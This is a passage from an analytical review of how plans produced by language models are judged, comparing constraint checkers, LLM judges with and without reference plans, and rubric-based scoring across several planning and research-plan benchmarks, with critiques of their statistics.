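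PlanBench doesn't require plans to match a reference either. AIMS's *PlanBench*, a data release from a Stanford lab, contains the benchmark's original verdicts on whether each plan was valid. The Oxford team applied a stricter standard than PlanBench and the San Francisco meetings benchmark do, because it had a judge compare plans with references. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) had run formal plans through a verifier. For plans in ordinary language, it either translated the task into PDDL first or compared the extracted answer with the expected one.

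A program can also give partial credit. Ge and Guo's partial score for a trip is the share of days the traveller spends in the same city as in the reference. For meetings, it is the number of valid meetings divided by the number in the reference, capped at 1. The program skips invalid steps instead of stopping. Over all three tasks, the same GPT-4o-mini responses scored 22% when plans had to be fully correct and 50% with partial credit.

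### What a constraint checker could have settled

A program can also check a plan against the request instead of a reference plan. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) wrote such programs for Natural Plan's trip and meeting tasks. They left out the calendar tasks because a program can solve those by trying every possible time.

The checker scored each plan and described its faults, and a language model used this feedback to improve a pool of up to 800 candidate plans. On the meeting tasks, this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's success rate from 20.8% with a single attempt to 85.0%.

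For trips, *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) replaced exact matching with a program that computes the share of constraints a plan meets. Many trips had met every constraint but visited the cities in a different order from the reference or used different flights, which contradicts the original claim that every trip has only one solution. Two of the researchers checked the program against their own assessment of 100 plans written by GPT-4.1. It was exactly right on 95 and made minor errors on the other five, such as misreading a constraint.

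A checker like this would have settled most of the doubts about the Oxford scores:

| Task | What the checker would do | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Accept every time that suits everyone and meets the other requests | Nothing, if the request is clear |
| San Francisco meetings | Accept any workable plan that includes the largest possible number of friends | Nothing, once a search has found that number |
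| Trips | Accept any workable order of cities and list the constraints that a plan breaks | How to count a travel day |

The list of broken constraints would be especially useful for GPT-5.4's trips. The checker would still reject a plan that ran two days over, but an overrun equal to the number of flights would suggest that the counting rule was the cause, while a nonexistent flight would suggest poor planning. The checker would also give the same verdict on the same plan every time. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) takes this approach to Natural Plan's calendar and meeting tasks, and marks an output correct if it satisfies all the constraints.

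The benchmark has to state the counting rule because no checker can choose it. *TREK* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, handles a similar problem well. It rejects itineraries that leave too little time to travel between places, and it gives agents a tool that computes travel times with the same formula as the grader, so no agent can fail because of a rule it had no way to look up.

La Malfa and colleagues want people to validate benchmarks rigorously before using them. A small audit found errors in *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as the software in transit ticket kiosks. An independent annotator checked 50 cases and confirmed all 38 routes, 36 of 38 fares and 49 of 50 outcomes. One of the two disputed fares was wrong because it was for two adults when the case required the price for one. A follow-up found that 90 of the benchmark's 114 dates had the wrong day of the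 week, though this changed none of the expected outcomes.

### Is judging a plan an ill-posed task?

La Malfa and colleagues conclude more generally that using a language model to judge whether a plan is correct is difficult and "potentially, ill-posed". They argue that a judge that hasn't been proven better than the planner may be unable to solve the task itself, in which case it can't tell a right plan from a wrong one. This worry is reasonable for blind judging, since judges grade badly on questions they can't answer.

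The argument applies less well to their own study, because GPT-5-mini had the reference plan and didn't need to solve the task. The faults the team documented were in the references, so a stronger judge that looked for a match would have rejected the same correct plans. A judge also doesn't always have to be better than the planner. VAL, which can't plan at all, checks block plans almost perfectly. Being able to solve a task doesn't guarantee good judgement, because GPT-4 could plan some of Natural Plan's trips and still rejected a correct one when it counted the days differently.

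La Malfa and colleagues suggest that it would be better to have the planner write its answer in a fixed format and to compare that answer with the known solution. This would remove the variation between gradings, but Natural Plan already scores calendars and trips in essentially this way, and the comparison would still reject a 10:00 meeting for Harold and Patrick. Testing the formatted answer against the constraints instead would remove the variation and accept the 10:00 meeting.

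It is fair to call the judge's task "ill-posed" when a correct plan differs from the reference. The judge should reject the plan because it doesn't match, but should also accept it because it does what the user asked. A judge with no clear rule for choosing between these may give different verdicts on different runs, which could account for some of the variation that the Oxford team measured. Telling the judge to accept valid alternatives removes the contradiction, but the judge must then determine for itself whether a plan that differs from the reference is valid.

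## Household and tool-use plans graded against human labels

Household chores and tasks for software tools rarely come with a formal model, and they have too many acceptable plans to list. Researchers therefore test judges on these plans by having people label them and counting how often the judge gives the same label. In the largest of these tests, the best judge matched the human labels on 92% of plans when its prompt included a worked solution, and on 81% when it didn't.

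### Finding the faults in a household plan

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tests language models as judges on TEACh, a collection of records of people doing chores in a simulated home. One person, the Commander, sets a goal, and another, the Driver, operates a robot. Drivers sometimes pick up things they don't need or forget a step, and a robot trained to imitate them would learn to do the same. The researchers treated each record as a plan and had the models look for its faults.

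The plans come from 100 episodes of 15 household tasks, with 1,408 actions in total, or about 14 per plan. The judge's prompt contains the goal and the list of actions, but no picture of the room. The judge must explain what each action does, tag any that the goal doesn't need with REMOVE, and list any missing steps under MISSING. For example, if the goal is to make coffee in a mug, picking up a potato should get a REMOVE tag. This standard is stricter than validity. The eight-action block plan that stacks C on B and takes it off again is valid, but a judge following this prompt should flag those steps as unnecessary.

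The researchers compared the judges' tags with human labels for the same plans. Recall is the share of faults that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 100 faults in the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 8 |
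| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 13 |
| Rule-based program | 22% | 71% | 9 |

DeepSeek-R1 raised no false alarms but missed about a third of the faults. GPT o4-mini found 12 more of every 100 faults but raised about six false alarms. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Removing a necessary step can make a plan fail, while leaving in an unnecessary one usually wastes time, so DeepSeek-R1 may suit a program that edits plans automatically. A person who reviews every flag would probably prefer GPT o4-mini because it finds more faults.

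These rates apply to single faults. If a plan had three faults and a judge had an independent 80% chance of finding each one, it would find all three about 51% of the time.

The judges were good at catching faults that are obvious from a few lines, such as turning off a microwave that was never on, or picking up a remote control while cooking. They often missed inefficiencies spread over a long stretch of the plan, as when the Driver picks up an object long before using it. They also flagged some necessary steps. In one plan for setting a dinner table, the Driver places a plate, then picks up and places a second one. Both appear in the record as "Plate", and a judge flagged the second pickup as unnecessary, though someone watching the robot would see that there were two plates.

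The human labels are open to question too. The paper doesn't report how many people labelled each plan or how often they agreed, and the researchers acknowledge that deciding which actions are necessary involves subjective judgement.

### Stopping when the judge stops objecting

In the full method, a second model, the planner, edits the plan as the judge directed, and the judge checks the new version. The loop ends when the judge flags no more faults or after five rounds. Gemini 2.5 was the best judge overall, finding 89% of faults with 99% precision when it was also the planner. GPT o4-mini reached the highest recall, 90%, with DeepSeek-R1 as the planner, but its precision fell to 80%, or more than 20 false alarms per 100 actual faults. The two figures in the paper's headline claim, up to 90% recall and 100% precision, come from different judges.

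The loop finished when the judge stopped objecting, which had happened for 62% of plans after one round, 89% after two, 96.5% after three and 99.7% after five. In their conference slides, Hariharan and colleagues describe the three-round result as "96.5% of plans fixed". But the figures don't measure whether faults were fixed, since a judge that never objected would reach 100% in the first round without any being corrected.

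The paper's formal argument assumes that each round reduces the expected number of faults by at least a fixed fraction δ, so that at most (1 − δ)^*k* of them are expected to remain after *k* rounds. With δ = 0.5, three rounds would leave at most an eighth of the faults. This assumption may not hold, because a fault that the judge doesn't recognise in round one may be just as hard for it to recognise in round five. DeepSeek-R1 found 68% of faults in a single pass and the same percentage after the full loop with itself as the planner.

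A better test would be to have people check whether each final plan achieves its goal. Hariharan and colleagues give no figure for that.

### What a tool-use plan contains

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on plans for using software tools. Its 4,209 cases cover 22 categories, including financial modelling, travel and graphic design, and many involve images or video. A judge grades each plan without running it, though the researchers had agents carry out some plans in a separate experiment.

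In 1,109 of the cases, the model must write the whole plan at once. Its prompt contains the user's request, a description of each tool, and an instruction to assume that every tool works and that the request can be met. The model writes a summary of its strategy and then a tool chain, an ordered list of tool calls. Each call includes the tool's name, its inputs and the reason for using it. Because no tool has run yet, an input can be a description, such as "the list of frames returned from step 1".

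In one case, the user wants to buy all the toy cars in a picture for three nephews, plus enough extra cars to give each nephew the same number. Orders of four or more cars get a 15% discount. GPT-5's plan counts the cars, works out how many more to buy, and then calculates the bill from the original count. If the picture shows four cars, the user needs six, but the plan would calculate the bill for only four. Every call in the plan is possible and seems sensible, so a judge has to follow the numbers from one call to the next to find the mistake.

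In another 900 cases, the model gets the record of a half-finished task, including what each tool returned, and must predict the next one, two or three actions. The other 2,200 cases are versions of these two kinds with useless tools added, a broken tool or an impossible task.

### A verdict, a grade and six types of error

The judge checks each plan for six types of error. The examples in the last column are hypothetical, except the one for a logic error, which is GPT-5's mistake.

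| Type of error | What the plan does wrong | Example for the toy cars |
|---|---|---|
| Goal understanding | Misreads what the user wants | Researches the history of the cars |
| Incompleteness | Leaves out part of the task, or stops too early | Never checks whether the cars divide equally |
| Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit instruction | Applies the discount to an order of three cars |
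| Logic | Has steps in an unworkable order or without what they depend on | Prices the original number of cars |
| Tool use | Misunderstands a tool or its inputs | Gives the picture to a tool that accepts only numbers |
| Hallucination | Uses a tool that doesn't exist or facts that nobody supplied | Makes up the price of a car |

A plan can have several errors at once, and a single error makes the verdict "incorrect". The judge also gives a grade from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so that near misses get some credit. For whole plans, the levels are:

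| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Sound, and solves the request |
| 0.8 | Almost perfect, with a minor error |
| 0.6 | Has the main steps right but misses or spoils one key part |
| 0.4 | Has some correct steps in a sequence that doesn't work |
| 0.2 | Gets perhaps one simple step right |
| 0.0 | Has no merit |

The toy-car plan fails the verdict but would probably earn a grade of 0.6. The two measures can differ widely for the same model. On whole plans, GPT-4o was correct 19.5% of the time but had an average grade of 0.62. GPT-5 was correct 74.5% of the time, with an average grade of 0.91.

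The grading scale has two weaknesses. The full description of 0.8 requires a plan to follow the reference's logic closely, so a plan with an original approach and a small flaw doesn't clearly fit any level. The levels also mean something different when the model predicts only the next action. In that case, the type of error largely determines the grade, and a call to a nonexistent tool earns at most 0.2, even if the rest of the prediction is sensible. Averages for whole plans and next actions are therefore not directly comparable.

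### Where the references came from

Each case comes with a reference plan. Sun and colleagues started from five public datasets and from real requests to an online agent service. For four of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote simple requests as longer ones, invented tools that the longer requests needed, and simulated a complete run, including what each tool returned. One original request was for the price of the beers on a table, and the longer version adds a service charge, sales tax, a possible discount and a three-way split of the bill. For the fifth dataset and the real requests, the researchers kept the original records.

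A program then rejected any run that called a tool that was not on the list, and a language model checked for unrealistic requests and the six types of error. Two of three researchers independently reviewed each of the 1,109 whole-plan cases, and the third settled disagreements. Claude turned each approved run into a summary and a tool chain without the tools' results.

This is more checking than many benchmarks get, but 639 of the 1,109 whole-plan references come from simulated runs. Nobody has carried out these plans, and some can't be carried out because they use invented tools. Claude was also told to make every simulated call succeed, so a reference that would fail in practice could look flawless in its record, and the human reviewers had to catch such faults by reading.

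The researchers describe each reference as one workable solution, not the only one or necessarily the best. Likewise, their prompt for whole plans has the judge check whether the plan would solve the request, not whether it resembles the reference, and examine any fundamentally different approach critically. In the Oxford study of schedules and trips, the judge instead looked for a match with a single reference.

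### Grading with and without the reference

To choose a judge, the researchers labelled 720 plans by hand, 60 from each of 12 models. Three models then graded the same plans with the reference in the prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro also graded them without it. The published precision and recall imply that people marked 413 plans correct and 307 incorrect, and the number of each kind of mistake can be calculated from the same figures. "Grade error" is the average difference between the judge's grade and the human grade.

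| Judge | Agreement | Incorrect plans accepted | Correct plans rejected | Cohen's kappa | Grade error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 44 of 307 | 12 of 413 | 0.84 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 28 of 307 | 54 of 413 | 0.77 | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 114 of 307 | 40 of 413 | 0.55 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no reference | 80.8% | 96 of 307 | 42 of 413 | 0.60 | 0.118 |

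With the reference, Gemini 3 Pro's kappa is about the same as that of the AMA-Bench judge, which only had to compare short answers. Without the reference, wrong verdicts rose from 56 to 138, far more than chance could explain.

Gemini 3 Pro rejected fewer correct plans with the reference (12) than without it (42), even though a reference could lead a judge to reject good plans that take another route. It also accepted fewer than half as many incorrect plans. The reference probably helped by showing the judge what the task involves. For example, a reference for the toy cars that included the price of the larger order would draw attention to the step that GPT-5 got wrong. Experts' answers had helped judges of finance questions in much the same way.

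But a reference doesn't make up for a weak judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with the reference than Gemini 3 Pro did without it, even though Claude had helped to write the references. On mathematics questions, a reference was enough for even a very small model, because the model only had to recognise the same answer in another form. A judge of plans still has to work out whether a sequence of steps that differs from the reference would succeed.

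The best judge also depends on which mistake matters more. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest agreement, and the researchers chose it for the benchmark. But GPT-5 accepted only 9% of the incorrect plans, compared with 14% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it may be safer for screening plans before an agent carries them out. All three judges date from 2025, and newer models may depend less on the reference.

These figures may overstate the benefit of the reference, because the researchers who labelled the plans had also checked the references. If they overlooked a problem in a reference, they could overlook it again in a plan, and a judge that relied on the reference would agree with them. Labels from people who had never read the references would avoid this. The paper also doesn't report how often two people agreed on the 720 plans, so it isn't clear how much room for improvement the remaining 8% leaves.

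### Correct plans that differ from the reference

While labelling, the researchers noted which correct plans differed from the reference. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 50 of these 54 plans (92.6%), compared with 209 of the 213 identical to the reference. Sun and colleagues conclude that the judge doesn't treat the reference as the only correct solution.

These two groups contain 267 plans, while people marked 413 plans correct. The paper doesn't identify the subset, which probably consists of the cases where the model predicted only the next action or two. A whole plan averages about 12 steps, each with inputs and a written reason, so it would be very surprising if 213 whole plans were identical to their references.

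The success rates also suggest that half of the 720 labelled plans were next-action predictions. If so, 267 correct next-action predictions out of 360 would be 74%, and the other 146 correct plans would be 41% of the remaining 360. These rates are close to the 12 models' averages on 300 tasks that the researchers tested in both forms, which were 76% for the next action and 42% for whole plans.

Subtracting these groups from the totals shows how the judges treated the other 146 correct plans, provided that both sets of figures come from the same verdicts:

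| Judge | Accepted, different from reference | Accepted, identical to reference | Accepted, other correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 of 54 | 209 of 213 | 142 of 146 |
| GPT-5 | 52 of 54 | 192 of 213 | 115 of 146 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51 of 54 | 204 of 213 | 118 of 146 |

If the last column consists of whole plans, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rejected about a fifth of the correct ones, while Gemini 3 Pro rejected only 3%. That 3% would be a better result for Gemini 3 Pro than the 92.6%, because most whole plans probably differ from their references. But the calculation is indirect, and the researchers could settle the question by publishing the figures for whole plans.

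GPT-5 also rejected 21 predictions that were identical to a reference in its prompt. Some judges of trivia answers had made the same mistake. The instructions for next actions count a vague input as an error, and GPT-5 may have applied that rule to the reference's own wording.

All the plans in this comparison were correct, so it doesn't show how often a judge accepts a plan that takes a different route and fails.

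### Which models gain from the judge's mistakes

The researchers also compared human and judge scores for each model to see whether Gemini 3 Pro favours its own plans. The table converts their percentages into numbers of plans out of 60. The totals differ by one and three plans from those implied by precision and recall, which is too little to matter.

| Model that wrote the plans | Correct according to people | Correct according to Gemini 3 Pro | Difference |
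|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 51 | −1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47 | 49 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 49 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 46 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38 | 41 | +3 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 31 | 34 | +3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30 | 31 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 33 | +4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 26 | 29 | +3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23 | 24 | +1 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 19 | 24 | +5 |

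The judge's leniency is very unlikely to be due to chance. It raised the scores of ten models and lowered only GPT-5's. If its mistakes were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a split this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. The full set of verdicts is stronger evidence, since the judge accepted 44 incorrect plans and rejected only 12 correct ones.

The judge also narrowed the gap between the two best models. People put GPT-5 five plans ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (86.7% against 78.3%), while the judge put it two ahead (85.0% against 81.7%). A lenient judge would be expected to narrow the gap somewhat, because it can mistakenly accept more plans from a model that has more incorrect ones. GPT-5 had eight incorrect plans, Gemini 3 Pro had 13, and InternVL3.5-30B had 41. At the judge's average error rates, however, this would narrow the gap between the top two by only about one plan,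 rather than three.

The rest could easily be chance. The judge makes about five mistakes per 60 plans. If these fall at random, they will typically shift the gap between two models by about three plans in either direction, which is the size of the shift observed here. The gap in the human labels is also uncertain. With 60 plans per model, GPT-5's lead of 8.3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points, so another sample could put Gemini 3 Pro ahead.

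Gemini 3 Pro raised its own score by two plans and the scores of the other 11 models by an average of 2.4. This gives no sign that it favours its own plans, but 60 plans are too few to rule out a bias of several percentage points.

### When a rule decides the verdict

Sun and colleagues report no separate test of the judge on the 2,200 adapted cases. For many of these cases, the judge's prompt specifies what to look for. When the researchers add useless tools to a task, for example, the judge gets a list of those tools and must mark a plan incorrect if it uses any of them.

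This rule can penalise a plan for a harmless extra step. GPT-5 wrote a plan for studying where clownfish have become an invasive species, and the judge graded it 1.0. The researchers then added a tool that looks up the classification of marine species. GPT-5's new plan called that tool in its eighth step and got 0.0, though the extra call might only have wasted a little time. A program could also apply this rule more reliably than a language model by comparing the names of the tools in the plan with the list.

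In the 400 impossible tasks, the only correct response is to refuse or, in some cases, to ask for the missing information. For example, one user wants an agent to send an email to an address he mentioned in a phone call that morning. The judge's prompt includes an explanation that the request depends on private information the agent can't get, which helps the judge as a reference would. Without it, a judge would first have to notice that the address is missing, and the models under test often failed to notice such gaps. GPT-5 refused only 40% of the tasks with missing information, compared with 80% of those with contradictory constraints.

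### Judging steps after an agent has taken them

A judge can also grade an agent after it has acted. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, March 2026) used a judge to follow agents through 104 tasks on live websites. A model first breaks each task into subgoals, then carries them out by clicking and typing. After each subgoal, the judge gets a list of the actions so far, a note of whether each one worked, and a text version of the current page, and decides whether the agent has achieved the subgoal. At the end, the judge gets the full history and decides whether the agent has completed the task.

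One task was to find the deals at an amusement park called Great Escape on the Six Flags website, and one subgoal was to select the park from a menu. A judge reading only the plan would have had little reason to object to this step. But the menu didn't respond as expected, and every attempt to select the park failed. The judge marked the subgoal as not achieved, citing those failures.

The researchers agreed with 41 of the 50 subgoal verdicts they checked (82%) and 43 of the 50 final verdicts on whole tasks (86%). With samples this small, the judge's true agreement rate could be from about 69% to 90% for subgoals and from 74% to 93% for whole tasks, so it isn't clear that its final verdicts were more accurate.

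The paper doesn't separate wrongly accepted runs from wrongly rejected ones, which matters because most runs fail. Even when the agent had a plan written by people, the judge counted only 36% of tasks as successful. If the true rate is similar, a judge that rejected every run would be right about 64% of the time.

These figures are lower than Gemini 3 Pro's 92.2%, but the judge here was GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, and the tasks were different. The gap therefore doesn't show that seeing the execution is less useful than having a reference. A fair comparison would have one judge grade the same plans with and without a record of their execution.

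The judge doesn't have to predict what each action will do, because the record shows the result, but it still has to interpret that result. In one run, an agent had to filter for a company's Safety department. It clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices. In the main experiments, GPT-5-nano was both agent and judge, so it could misread a page the same way in both roles. After a wrong verdict, the agent may move on from an unfinished subgoal or repeat one it has already achieved.

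A judge that sees the execution is grading the execution as well as the plan. With plans written by people, the agent achieved every subgoal in only 38.5% of cases, and Aghzal and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to clicking and typing in the right places. A good plan may therefore still end in a failed run.

The study also used GPT-5-nano to compare the agents' plans with the human-written ones step by step, but the researchers report no human check of those comparisons. When an agent failed, it could write a new plan based on what it had learned. For plans in a format based on PDDL, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 68% to 59% after this revision, and the share missing rose from 2% to 15%. Yet the agents achieved more subgoals and completed more tasks, probably partly because they had a second attempt. The rise in missing steps can be explained by the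 fact that an agent that kept its original plan had to list only the remaining steps, so a comparison with the full human plan would count the finished ones as missing.

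## Research plans scored with rubrics

Researchers often grade a research plan on each criterion in a rubric and combine the grades into a score, because a single verdict doesn't show where the plan is strong or weak. For example, a plan can ask the right question but test it with the wrong data, or propose sound experiments that cost far more than necessary.

A rubric score can mislead in two ways. The judge may apply the rubric differently from an expert, for example by accepting a plan that promises to handle a problem without explaining how. Or the rubric may not capture what makes a plan good, in which case even a judge that applies it perfectly will give the wrong score. There is much less evidence about rubrics than about judges, because most studies concentrate on the judge, whose agreement with experts is easy to count.

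### From a research goal to a score

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract research goals and rubrics from published papers. One goal is to improve the documentation of software tools that language models use. The existing documentation was written for people and is often incomplete or wrong. A plan for this goal must describe an automatic method that revises the documentation based on what happens when models use the tools. The method must work for many tools and keep up as they change.

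The rubric for this goal has ten items. For each item, the judge checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. That part should satisfy the whole item, be specific, have no overlooked flaws, give good reasons, cost no more than necessary, raise no ethical problems and fit the rest of the plan. An item counts as met only if the judge finds no violations.

Suppose a plan has a language model try every tool, rewrite the documentation to explain the errors it ran into, and do this five times. The table shows how a judge might grade this plan. The items are shortened from the real rubric, but the plan and the verdicts are hypothetical.

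| Rubric item | What the plan proposes | Violation | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no manual work | Scripts run every step | None | Yes |
| Revises repeatedly, using feedback from tool use | Five rounds of trials and rewriting | None | Yes |
| Corrects inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate text | Compares each description with what the tool does | None | Yes |
| Scales to many tools | Says that it will scale, but not how | Not specific | No |
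| Stays current as tools change | Repeats the trials after every software update | None | Yes |
| Learns by trial and error | Has the model try each tool | None | Yes |
| Explores a wide range of uses | Takes all its test inputs from one short list | Item not satisfied | No |
| Decides when to stop by comparing successive versions | Always runs five rounds | Item not satisfied | No |
| Handles complex settings and sources of error | Tries every combination of settings | Too costly | No |
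| Works with different language models | Repeats the tests with three models | None | Yes |

The plan meets six of the ten items and scores 0.6. A more lenient grader, who accepted any item the plan addressed at all, would also accept the items about scaling and complex settings and give it 0.8. The two graders could agree about what the plan proposes and differ only in how strictly they read the rubric.

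The first five items come from requirements stated in the goal, and the other five cover things the goal doesn't mention. The unstated ones can test whether a planner thinks of what an expert would, but also whether it happens to choose the same method as the original paper. For example, a plan could use a different rule from the one in the item about stopping, and stop when new documentation no longer reduces models' mistakes. That would prevent needless revision at least as well, but a judge that read the item literally would reject it.

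### Rubrics taken from published papers

*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to build a benchmark. The researchers selected 200 papers that earned a spotlight or a talk at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and left out any that appeared online early enough to be in the tested models' training data. A language model extracted the central idea and a research plan from each paper, and the researchers generated a rubric from the plan. The model under test gets only the idea and must write its own plan.

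The rubric consists of yes-or-no questions in five sections: introduction, key literature, methods, initial experiments, and resources and ethics. The score for each section is the share of questions answered yes, and the plan's score is the average of the five. With a one-line prompt, GPT-5 averaged 61%, 48%, 71%, 57% and 74% on the sections, or 62% overall. The sections count equally, so a plan loses as much for weak references as for weak methods. A question in a three-question section would be worth three times as much as one in a nine-question section.

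One of the papers asks whether "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it was trained to refuse, also make its answers worse. Its rubric includes these questions, which the judge answered for a plan by GPT-5:

| Section | Question, shortened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Does the plan note that existing tests neglect how capable the model remains? | Yes |
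| Key literature | Does it cite a particular paper or similar work on rewriting prompts repeatedly? | No |
| Methods | Does it define a measure of how useful the answers are? | Yes |
| Initial experiments | Does it examine whether the loss is greater on harder tasks? | No |
| Resources and ethics | Does it consider that people could misuse the tests? | Yes |

The question about methods would apply to almost any good plan for this idea, since the study couldn't work without such a measure. The question about harder tasks is more debatable. The analysis is sensible, but a researcher with little time could leave it out of the initial experiments.

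To test the judges, two people independently answered every rubric question for 30 plans, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 88.4% of the answers (Cohen's kappa 0.77). Five models then answered the same questions. Precision and recall in the table are for yes answers, averaged over papers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | $0.17 |
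| o4-mini | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.84 | $0.07 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | $0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | $0.07 |

GPT-5's answers to these questions were very close to people's. All five judges were biased towards yes, and about a quarter of the weaker judges' yes answers were wrong. The researchers chose o4-mini to grade the benchmark. It had also extracted the ideas and plans from the papers, and it was one of the planners under test, so it graded some of its own work. Any preference for its own plans wasn't enough to put it first, since it scored 46% with the one-line prompt, far behind GPT-5.

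The check on the rubrics was much smaller. Eight researchers and PhD students each chose one paper from their own field and rated how well the rubric's questions covered the essential parts of a plan. The average ratings for its different parts ranged from 4.0 to 4.75 out of 5, where 4 means "acceptable with some issues". This suggests the rubrics have few serious gaps, but it doesn't show whether good plans that take another approach would fail them. Testing that would require experts to write or collect such plans and grade them.

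This kind of rubric also rewards coverage. When Huang and colleagues let GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write longer plans, both scored higher. Some of the extra text may have been useful detail, but a plan can also gain points by mentioning many analyses without deciding which ones matter. GPT-5 stayed ahead when the researchers limited plan length, so its lead didn't come from writing more.

### Revising the rubric until the judge agrees

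*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced SCOPE, a benchmark of 300 tasks from machine-learning papers. A model gets a description of a new method and designs the experiments to test it. GPT-5.2 compares the design with the one in the original paper and gives six scores from 0 to 5. Three are for the main experiment, the ablation studies (which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes) and any further analysis. The other three are for the choice of datasets, baselines (existing methods to compare with) and metrics. A serious fault, such as an invented dataset, reduces the score for that part to zero.

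One expert scored each of 60 designs with the same rubric as the judge. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences in score more than small ones, ranged from 0.73 for baselines to 0.80 for ablation studies. Most disagreements were by a single point.

These figures are weak evidence because of how the researchers obtained them. They compared the judge's scores with the expert's, revised the rubric and the prompt to reduce the differences, and repeated this until agreement was high enough, so the agreement they reported was almost guaranteed to be high. Some revisions probably cleared up real ambiguities and would help with any design, but others may have fitted the rubric to this expert's opinions of these 60 designs. A fair test would leave the rubric unchanged and compare the judge with experts on new designs.

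Liu and colleagues also conclude that the judge is about as reliable as a second human rater, but they report no scores from one, so nobody knows how often two experts would agree on these designs. The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for baselines runs from 0.55 to 0.87, even before allowing for the revisions.

Revising a rubric to increase agreement between graders can make it a worse measure of quality. Two graders may disagree about whether a dataset is suitable, but rarely about whether it appears in the original paper. If they check only whether a plan's dataset appears in the paper, they will agree more often, but plans that use good alternatives will lose points.

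SCOPE's rubric compares a design's datasets with those the original researchers used. A dataset is "key" if the researchers used it in their main experiment and at least two other experiments. A design that uses none of the key datasets but chooses reasonable alternatives gets 1 out of 5. The judge scores the main experiment only on whether its steps make sense, regardless of which datasets the design names.

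This difference could explain part of the study's main finding. Every model scored lower on datasets, baselines and metrics than on the three kinds of experiment, by an average of 2.78 points out of 15. The researchers conclude that models are better at planning experiments than at choosing what to use in them. That may be true, since some designs included invented datasets or unsuitable metrics. But the rubric is also stricter about departures from the paper when scoring datasets, baselines and metrics. Experts who had not seen the paper could help separate these explanations by rating whether each chosen dataset suits the task.

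### Whether to give partial credit

If a judge can answer only yes or no, a plan that handles three of four sources of error must either pass or fail the item. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, tested a third option, "partially satisfied". Their benchmark grades research reports that AI agents compile from the web, not plans, but both are long answers with many acceptable forms. People wrote all 2,593 criteria, which cover 101 requests.

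Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. The judge's grade counts as 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

(sum of each weight × its grade) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

Suppose a rubric gives two criteria weights of 5 and 3, and a fault a weight of −2. A report that satisfies the first criterion, partly satisfies the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 1.5) ÷ 8 = 0.81, or 5 ÷ 8 = 0.63 without partial credit. An empty page scores 0, but would score 0.2 under the usual formula for training rewards, which also gives credit for avoiding faults.

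The researchers compared three judges with nine human annotators using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each grade. Macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two grades, but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

Part of this drop occurs because random guessing scores lower with three grades than with two. The exact chance levels depend on how often people gave each grade, but if all grades were equally common, guessing would score about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. On that assumption, with two grades the judges achieved 43% to 52% of the possible improvement over guessing, and with three they achieved 29% to 35%. Partial credit still made agreement worse, but by less than the drop in raw scores.

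The two-grade figures also come from merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied", so cases where a person gave one of these grades and the judge gave the other count as agreements. Macro F1 also penalizes three-grade scoring heavily, because a mix-up between "satisfied" and "partially satisfied" counts as much as one between "satisfied" and "not satisfied".

The three agents in the study ranked in the same order with or without partial credit. Gemini's research agent scored 68% with it and 62% without, OpenAI's scored 66% and 60%, and Perplexity's scored 57% and 49%. Yes-or-no grading loses little when ranking systems this far apart, but someone who wants to improve a plan may still need to know which parts are nearly right.

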